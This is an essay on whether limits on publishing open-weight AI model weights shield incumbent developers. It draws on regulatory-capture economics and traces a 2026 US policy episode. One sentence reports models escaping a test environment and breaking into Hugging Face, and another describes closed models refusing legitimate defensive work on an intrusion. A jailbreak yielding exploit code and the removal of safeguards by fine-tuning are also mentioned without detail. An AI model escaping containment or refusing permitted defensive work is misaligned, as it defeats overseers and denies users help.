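# Designing restrictions on open-weight AI models that do not entrench leading developers

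## How could a limit on releasing model weights end up protecting established developers?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the models. Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones, and some governments doubt that the most capable open ones should stay free to download. Masnick reported in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the US administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in the summer of 2026.

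A release restriction is any rule that forbids, delays, licenses or sets conditions on publishing a model's parameters. Supporters say such rules are needed for safety, because publishing a model that can find holes in software or help design a pathogen makes it available to everyone at once, including criminals. Many critics expect the rules to reduce competition by shielding incumbents, the developers that already lead the market when a government writes the rule. The same rule can improve safety and also shield incumbents.

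### What publication does

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the product of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone else who holds the weights has that product without having paid for the training. A full open-source release would also include the training data and code, which most developers of "open" models withhold.

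Publishing a model's weights has "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. They can also remove the model's built-in refusals at little cost by retraining it on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. The developer of a closed model can patch it, block a user or withdraw the product, but a developer that has published weights can do none of this for the copies already in circulation. This irreversibility is a serious reason to act before publication, even if the rule also benefits established developers.

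Publishing weights also lowers prices. The seller of a closed model can set its own price while nobody else offers anything comparable. Once comparable weights are public, any company with suitable servers can run the model and sell access, and a large customer can run it in-house. None of them has to recover the cost of training, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The closed seller can then charge extra only for capabilities that are better than the public model's or available sooner.

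The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, the closed developer can sell the capability without a free rival. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the lag is six months, a rule that holds back open weights for another six months extends the closed developer's time without a free rival to about a year.

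The argument that open weights restrain prices is stronger than the evidence for it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says that building on open models can cost much less over the long term than continually paying a closed provider, but it does not measure the effect on closed models' prices. Three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' production use of AI through paid interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer. The figure suggests a concentrated market in which a free alternative would be valuable. It also suggests that most business customers have so far stayed with a few sellers even though free alternatives exist, so any restraint on prices may come more from the threat of switching than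 from switching itself.

### Forms of restriction

A government has at least seven ways to restrict release, and they burden closed and open-weight developers differently.

| Form | What it does | How it can favour a closed incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids publishing the weights of models above some line | The incumbent never planned to publish and gives nothing up |
| Licence | Requires a permit before publication | The incumbent needs no permit, or spreads its cost over far more sales |
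| Pre-release test | Makes publication depend on test results | The same model may pass as closed and fail as open, because testers must assume that users will strip out the safeguards |
| Delay | Holds the weights back for a set period | The incumbent sells the same capability in the meantime |
| Export or import control | Stops weights from leaving the country, or domestic firms from using foreign ones | An import limit removes the strongest free alternatives |
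| Procurement rule | Bars public agencies or their contractors from using certain models | Public contracts go to the remaining sellers |
| Official warning | Advises against certain models, without legal force | Cautious companies turn to a seller that stands behind its product |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires a plot. A closed developer escapes most of the burden because it does not publish weights.

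Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, among them Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. A US ban that bound only US publishers would leave those models available to download. American open-weight developers would lose business, American closed developers would gain less than they might hope, and Chinese developers could gain the most. Brookings similarly argues that rules penalising open weights at home would privilege closed systems there and hand leadership in open models to other countries. An import limit would close the gap, but Brookings compares the likely result to electric cars, where US tariffs shut out Chinese makers and left American buyers with higher prices and less choice. Files are also harder to stop than cars. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on weights work only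 at certain chokepoints.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as an alternative to both a ban and free publication. A developer would open a model further as it produced credible evidence that it could manage the risks. This is more flexible than a ban, but someone still has to decide what counts as credible evidence, and established developers may try to influence that decision.

### When has an industry captured a rule?

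In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things that an industry seeks from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. His main example was entry control. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. His example for substitutes was butter producers, who want to suppress margarine. An open-weight model is a cheap substitute for a closed one, so a release restriction could help an incumbent both by keeping out new rivals and by suppressing a substitute.

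Stigler's most relevant example is the US quotas on oil imports, which the government defended as necessary for supply in wartime. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that it did not take the cash because refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer, whereas quotas kept the benefit among existing firms. He added that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, since the treasury would have kept the profits. The example suggests asking of any safety restriction whether another instrument could achieve the same safety without handing the gain to existing firms.

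He also found cases where public and private interests both favored a rule. Trucks damaged roads and took freight from the railways, and by the early 1930s every US state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck serving one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but limited a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the railway, to 7,000. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were long enough to be safe from truck competition, and where more of the roads had a good surface. All three factors were statistically significant.

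Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase. Later critics thought Stigler had claimed too much. An essay in ProMarket calls the words "as a rule" the article's first weakness.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) gave the most careful reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation is repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused a good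 part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because almost any regulation redistributes money and so benefits someone.

Carpenter and Moss apply the standard to a rule on cotton dust in American workplaces. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had complied, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could equally have survived because of inertia, a legislature in which change is difficult, or public support. They concede that requiring proof of intent may miss some real capture, but accept this because they think false diagnoses of capture are far more common.

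To argue that a release restriction departs from the public interest, a critic needs a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If a regulator restricts a model that is no more dangerous than several that anyone can already download, the restriction appears to depart from the public interest. But the regulator may have been careless or frightened rather than captured. To show capture, the critic would also need records of what incumbents asked for and what changed as a result. Deciding whether leading developers captured the US rules of 2026 requires the same kind of evidence.

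Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse than it could have been, but the rule still leaves the public better off than having no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer. A weakly captured release restriction would need repair, and abolishing it would remove protection the public still benefits from.

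### Raising rivals' costs

Capture theory concerns how a rule comes about, while a separate line of economics explains why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared cutting prices to drive rivals out with raising rivals' costs. A firm that cuts its prices loses money now in the hope of profits later, and as the largest seller it loses money fastest. Raising rivals' costs requires no such sacrifice, because rivals then produce less or charge more and the firm can raise its own price at once, even if every rival survives. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it.

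Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Suppose a rule raises the fringe's cost of producing one more unit by ΔMC and the dominant firm's own cost per unit by ΔAC. If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the market price rises by some fraction *k* of the fringe's cost increase. The rule pays for the dominant firm when

*k* × ΔMC > ΔAC.

The fraction *k* lies between zero and one, and it is larger when buyers are slow to cut their purchases as prices rise. In a hypothetical case where *k* is 0.6 and the rule adds $1.00 to the fringe's unit cost and $0.20 to the leader's, the price rises by $0.60 and the leader gains $0.40 on every unit, even though its own costs have risen. Salop and Scheffman cite a real case, first analysed by Oliver Williamson, in which an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones. So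 a leading AI company's offer to bear the burden of a safety rule does not prove whether the company is sincere.

Licences and tests for AI models fit this economic model imperfectly, because most of their cost is fixed for each AI model, however many people use it. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs do harm mainly by driving firms out of a market or keeping them from entering. A $5 million testing programme would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion a year, and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The small company may leave, or never start. A developer that gives its weights away and earns its money from hosting and custom work has even less revenue to cover the cost. A ban goes further, because a developer cannot pay to make the free product legal.

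### Evidence from AI policy

The main study of capture in this field, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This includes rules that are too weak as well as rules that shut out competitors. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts. They were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, a few were from Europe, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which mattered most.

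Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means deciding which problems and remedies officials discuss at all, for instance by claiming that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13. The funding and steering of academic research came up in ten, and information management, in which companies withhold what regulators need to know or release only flattering examples, came up in nine. Officials' deference to celebrated technologists and influence over the media each came up in seven.

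These results give limited support to the fear that incumbents will use safety rules to keep competitors from winning their customers for years. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and most did not think that US policy was captured at the time. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully and so had no market to defend. The other thought barriers to entry irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Both reasons are weaker now, because developers have a large business market to defend and open-weight rivals have followed within months despite the expense of training. A third remark is more plausible today. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to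 match it. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating the results as a forecast.

Some interviewees also reported pressure in the opposite direction. One European interviewee described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its computing thresholds. Two others said that Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the open-weight developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would spare the company. Companies can therefore capture an exemption for open models too, and some accusations of capture come from companies that would profit if people believed them.

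More recently, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture into five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification in those articles was that regulation stifles innovation, an argument for fewer rules. They counted what journalists reported and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. Before discussion, the two readers of each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

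*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments sent to US agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities and civil society groups carried more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Companies do not seem to overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments, but the study did not cover their other routes, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

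Opinion is divided on the underlying risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that there is reason to worry because innovation is fast, regulators know less than the firms they regulate, and resources are concentrated in a few hands. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new regulatory moats in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. The latter point is more relevant here because an incumbent can profit from a release restriction without having asked for it.

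### Why design matters whatever the motive

A rule can benefit incumbents and still be justified, and drug approval is a familiar example. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman accepts that health and safety rules may do good on balance, and few people think medicines should go untested. Similarly, if an open release would let thousands of people attack hospitals, a government may be right to stop it even though a closed developer gains customers.

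A rule written in good faith can also entrench established developers. Even without lobbying, officials may choose a fixed threshold because it is easy to measure, require an expensive test because it is thorough, and leave the rule in force because nobody has time to review it. Small developers would close just as surely as if an established developer had drafted the rule. Officials can also misjudge a restriction's effect on safety. When Hugging Face, which hosts open models, investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company turned to an open-weight Chinese model, as Brookings recounts. A restriction that kept such models from defenders would undo some of its intended safety benefit.

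Motive therefore matters less to someone drafting a rule than to a historian judging it. Proving intent takes documents and years, but a drafter can include provisions that limit incumbents' gains from the start. These provisions restrain officials captured by industry and also correct the mistakes of honest officials.

Several design features could reduce the protection that a restriction gives established developers. A capability threshold would restrict models based on what they can do in tests, whereas a compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train them. A threshold that moves with what is already public would lift the restriction on a model once similar ones are available. Exemptions could spare small developers the fixed costs of compliance, but might let a dangerous model through. Bodies independent of the leading developers could set the threshold and run the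 tests. Lawmakers could require the regulator to publish its evidence and its estimate of the harm to competition. A sunset clause would end the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renewed it. All of these features could support a safety window, a limited period in which a dangerous capability is not freely available and defenders prepare for it. However, customers that the leading firms win during the window may stay with them after it closes.

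## Did leading developers capture the US frontier-model rules of 2026?

Leading developers probably did not capture the rules, at least in the way critics usually mean. Critics charge that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used fears about safety to obtain rules that would hold back open-weight rivals, but the rules the US government produced between June and August 2026 burden closed models and do not cover open-weight ones. The three companies did comment on a draft that many smaller competitors apparently never saw. The White House has withheld the final text, so outsiders cannot check what those comments changed.

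### The May draft and the June order

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It feared that a wide release would help hackers, so it gave access only to the government and selected companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. At least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated their support.

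President Trump called off the May 21 signing of the order a few hours beforehand, when executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that three people had spoken with him since the previous evening: Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. According to Semafor, the campaign succeeded because the callers could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

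This is the best-documented case of industry influence in the episode, and it came from opponents of the rule. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. But Trump may not have needed much persuading. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation", and he said publicly that the order might get in the way of the US lead over China. Government departments were also fighting over which would run the tests.

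Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, on June 2. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the benchmark threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order says that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for publishing AI models. It does not mention whether a covered model's weights will be public or private.

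The lobbying against the May draft seems to have achieved little. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes in the signed version. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14. The commerce secretary was also added to the consultations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

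Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that companies that stay out of a voluntary review could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. They also advise developers to consider getting security clearances for staff who will deal with the classified tests. A large company can do this more easily than a startup.

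Anthropic approved of the order and, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach. That work would have begun in late April, about six weeks before Trump signed the order. The contacts included the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. Such access gives a company the chance to influence which problems and remedies officials consider, though it is hard to see how a government could prepare to test a new kind of model without talking to the company that built it.

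### The restrictions on Fable

Ten days after the signing, the government acted against Anthropic, one of the order's supporters. Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. A US official told Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. The Next Web's *Anthropic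 won’t defend open weights* describes the directive as the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that other public models could do the same work. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. If so, the jailbreak added very little risk, though Anthropic was judging its own product. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's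 model-testing body, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The government relented in stages. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the terms (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

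This does not look like a government controlled by closed-model developers. Anthropic lost its best product for almost three weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its relations with Washington were already poor because the Pentagon had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An open-weight rival may have gained. The Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose by 33%.

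The settlement could still favour large developers in the long run. Anthropic promised the government early access to major models, dedicated teams for joint research and "a significant compute allocation" for testing. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and said it hoped these steps would become the basis for industry-wide rules. This fits a suggestion made to Wei and colleagues that large companies want the law to codify their own practices. A startup would struggle to match these commitments, and a developer that has published its weights cannot respond to a jailbreak by adding a filter to every copy. But one part of the proposed scale is more favourable to competitors, because a jailbreak scores low if widely available tools already offer the same capability.

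Both leading companies wanted firmer rules than the government's improvised decisions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify its review process. A company that has had to withdraw a product on a Friday evening because of a letter without details has an obvious reason to want a predictable procedure, even if it is not trying to disadvantage its rivals. Critics can also read the request as an attempt to write the rules for everyone else.

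### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

In July the argument moved to open-weight models, and the accusation of capture became much more direct. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot said the model still trailed the most powerful proprietary ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that the company published the weights on July 27.

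Before the weights were released, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". Its sources said parts of the administration had already tried to introduce de facto bans on foreign open-source models.

Lawfare relays a claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. If true, this would be strong evidence of intent, but it comes from one anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the administration, and "their allies" could mean almost anybody. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. According to an interview published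 by the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models as such, and officials were instead concerned about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open-weight.

The two companies did lobby in a milder way. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework. It also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning of "full AI communism" in a world dominated by open weights. The companies disagreed over a safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing every six months and let the state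 sue developers, and OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions.

A second dispute concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Anthropic therefore had a more direct commercial grievance than anyone else in the debate. The administration in effect distinguished ordinary distillation, which many developers use to make cheaper specialised models, from industrial-scale copying through fraudulent accounts, which it called theft. A rule limited to fraud need not hurt honest open-weight developers, but advocates of open models feared that officials would apply such a rule too broadly and restrict models made without distillation.

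### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, published a letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the text and a later list of more than 200 signatories. The letter says that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to use targeted rules against unlawful copying. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the letter never mentions China, although the dispute began over Chinese models.

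Most of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers. Mistral and Reflection develop open-weight models, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fund startups that build on cheap ones. Uber and Pinterest would like to pay less for the models they use. For many of these companies, a free model is a complement, a product that increases demand for what they sell. Their interest in open weights is as commercial as Anthropic's interest in paid access, though this does not make their arguments wrong.

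OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were missing from the original list but signed over the following weekend. Their signatures are weak evidence against the idea that closed-model developers formed a united front against open weights. OpenAI has an open model and Google has a cloud business, and a company that opposes "premature" restrictions can still support one later by arguing that it is no longer premature. Anthropic was then the only major AI laboratory that had not signed. Sacks wrote that the company would not stop until it had kneecapped open source, and the investor Bill Gurley attributed its reluctance to commercial strategy.

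Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate US businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but denied that this was the goal.

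The statement asked the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to act against industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, while exempting less capable ones from startups and universities. All three requests could benefit Anthropic. Export controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers that now make the strongest free alternatives to its products. The safety tests would apply to open and closed models alike, but open-weight models would be less likely to pass because their safeguards can be removed.

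The requests also rest on safety arguments that do not depend on Anthropic's profits. Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would gain a permanent military advantage, possibly with a model trained in secret and never published. Closing the US market to open-weight models would do nothing to prevent that. Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help an attacker weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence could take years. Both sides were guessing to some extent, and Amodei proposed settling the question by testing models before release.

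In June Anthropic complained that the government was restricting a capability that people could easily get elsewhere. Defenders of open weights said much the same in July, an awkward parallel that The Next Web noted. The cases differ, since Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that it could still monitor and withdraw. But the marginal-risk objection applies to both, and a regulator that accepts it for Fable should be willing to consider it from an open-weight developer.

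### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, although an official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. On August 4, staff presented the framework to a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration would not publish it, and that companies without an invitation still did not know what it contained.

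The framework's contents are known only through people who attended or received briefings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. During the 30-day review, a submitted model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access records, and the developer's employees would have only limited use of it.

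These terms weigh most heavily on the companies that critics accuse of capture. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the review to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta and Musk's SpaceX might escape it because their models were less advanced. Industry executives said that bypassing the review would be risky even though it was voluntary. The delay also shortens the time a closed developer has to sell a model before a free rival appears. Based on the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, a month's wait could cut that time by between a seventh and a quarter.

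Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller laboratories still worried the framework could push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. A hospital or bank may prefer a reviewed model to an unreviewed one, even if nobody has shown that the unreviewed one is dangerous. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Others saw exclusion as an advantage because it spares developers who are trying to catch up some regulatory obstacles.

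For now, more evidence supports the second view. Open-weight developers avoid a definite delay and some intrusive security conditions. The harm they fear depends on how customers will behave, which nobody has measured yet. That harm would become much more likely if public agencies or insurers began to require a government review, because a developer shut out of the process could then lose business even if no rule stopped it from publishing its weights.

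The exclusion is harder to explain on grounds of safety. A review before release is most useful when nobody can reverse the release, as with open weights. Nolan points out that the exclusion seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese open-weight releases that keep coming close to the American frontier. The June order did not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials must have added the distinction during the following two months.

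Chip and cloud companies were active in that period. The industry letter appeared a week before the deadline, and in the last week of July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. Nvidia, which also develops open-weight models, sent staff to the August meeting. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but nobody has published a record of what Huang asked for. The exemption could also have other explanations. A voluntary American review has little influence over Chinese developers, and the exemption adds little risk if US open models are still well below the threshold. Officials also had a new reason to focus on closed models, because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its own had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

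The exemption may be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the companies at the same meeting that the government was considering extending the rules to open-weight models. Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not appear to show that it has done so. Because the text is withheld, officials could change the rules' scope without most of the industry finding out.

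Both left and right opposed the secrecy of the White House framework. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing the framework. Defenders cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10.

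### What each side asked for and what it got

Comparing requests with outcomes helps to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, at least in identifying who sought each change and who got it.

| Who asked | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary government vetting | Adopted, with a shorter review than the May draft allowed |
| Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Abandon the May order | A delay of twelve days, then a similar order |
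| Anthropic and OpenAI | A codified review process | A framework, but unpublished and without a statute |
| Signatories of the July letter | No premature restrictions on open models | The August framework leaves open models out |
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests for capable open and closed models | Voluntary review of closed models only |
| The September coalition | Publication of the framework | Still unpublished on September 10 |

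The case against closed-model developers is mainly about access. They supported the order from the start, Anthropic worked with the officials who developed it, and three of them commented on the framework before most of the industry knew what was in it. This access may well have given them some advantage in preparing for reviews and choosing trusted partners. But they did not get a restriction on open weights, and they accepted a review that may delay their own products. They could still profit on balance, as in Salop and Scheffman's model. However, the direct costs fall on the leaders while open-weight developers are exempt, so any gain would have to come from customers preferring reviewed models.

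The evidence that companies on the other side influenced the outcome is at least as strong. The telephone calls in May stopped an order within hours, the review period shrank by two thirds, and open models were exempted after a large public campaign. Meta and SpaceX may avoid the review altogether. The exemption comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than anything the closed developers obtained, because it appears to depart from the order's security purpose and matches what its beneficiaries wanted. However, there is no proof that their lobbying caused it.

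A third explanation is that the rules came from conflicting aims within the government rather than from capture. Trump disliked regulation and wanted to stay ahead of China, the security agencies were alarmed by Mythos, and several departments wanted to be in charge. Such a government might easily create a voluntary review with a secret threshold, shut down a model one month, and exempt a whole class of models two months later. This explanation fits the Fable affair best, since no company is known to have asked for the shutdown.

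The most reasonable conclusion is that several companies influenced the rules, but none has been shown to have captured them. Strong capture by the closed-model developers seems unlikely because they failed to get much of what they wanted. Weak capture, where their comments made the framework somewhat worse for competitors, is still possible and would be hard to detect from outside. Comparing the draft that the three companies saw with their comments and the final text would resolve much of the uncertainty. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, but the final text alone would not show who asked for what.

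## Should the threshold measure computing power, company size or capability?

A release restriction needs a test for which models it covers. The US order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark of model capabilities, but most AI laws now in force start from the computing power used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Neither the EU's law nor California's stops a developer from publishing a model's weights merely because the model exceeds the threshold. A legislature that wanted to restrict publication would probably still start from one of these definitions, because lawyers and companies already know them.

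### Computing power

A common approximation for a language model's training compute, the number of operations used to train it, is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, gives 37 billion for *N* and 14.8 trillion for *D*. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European line.

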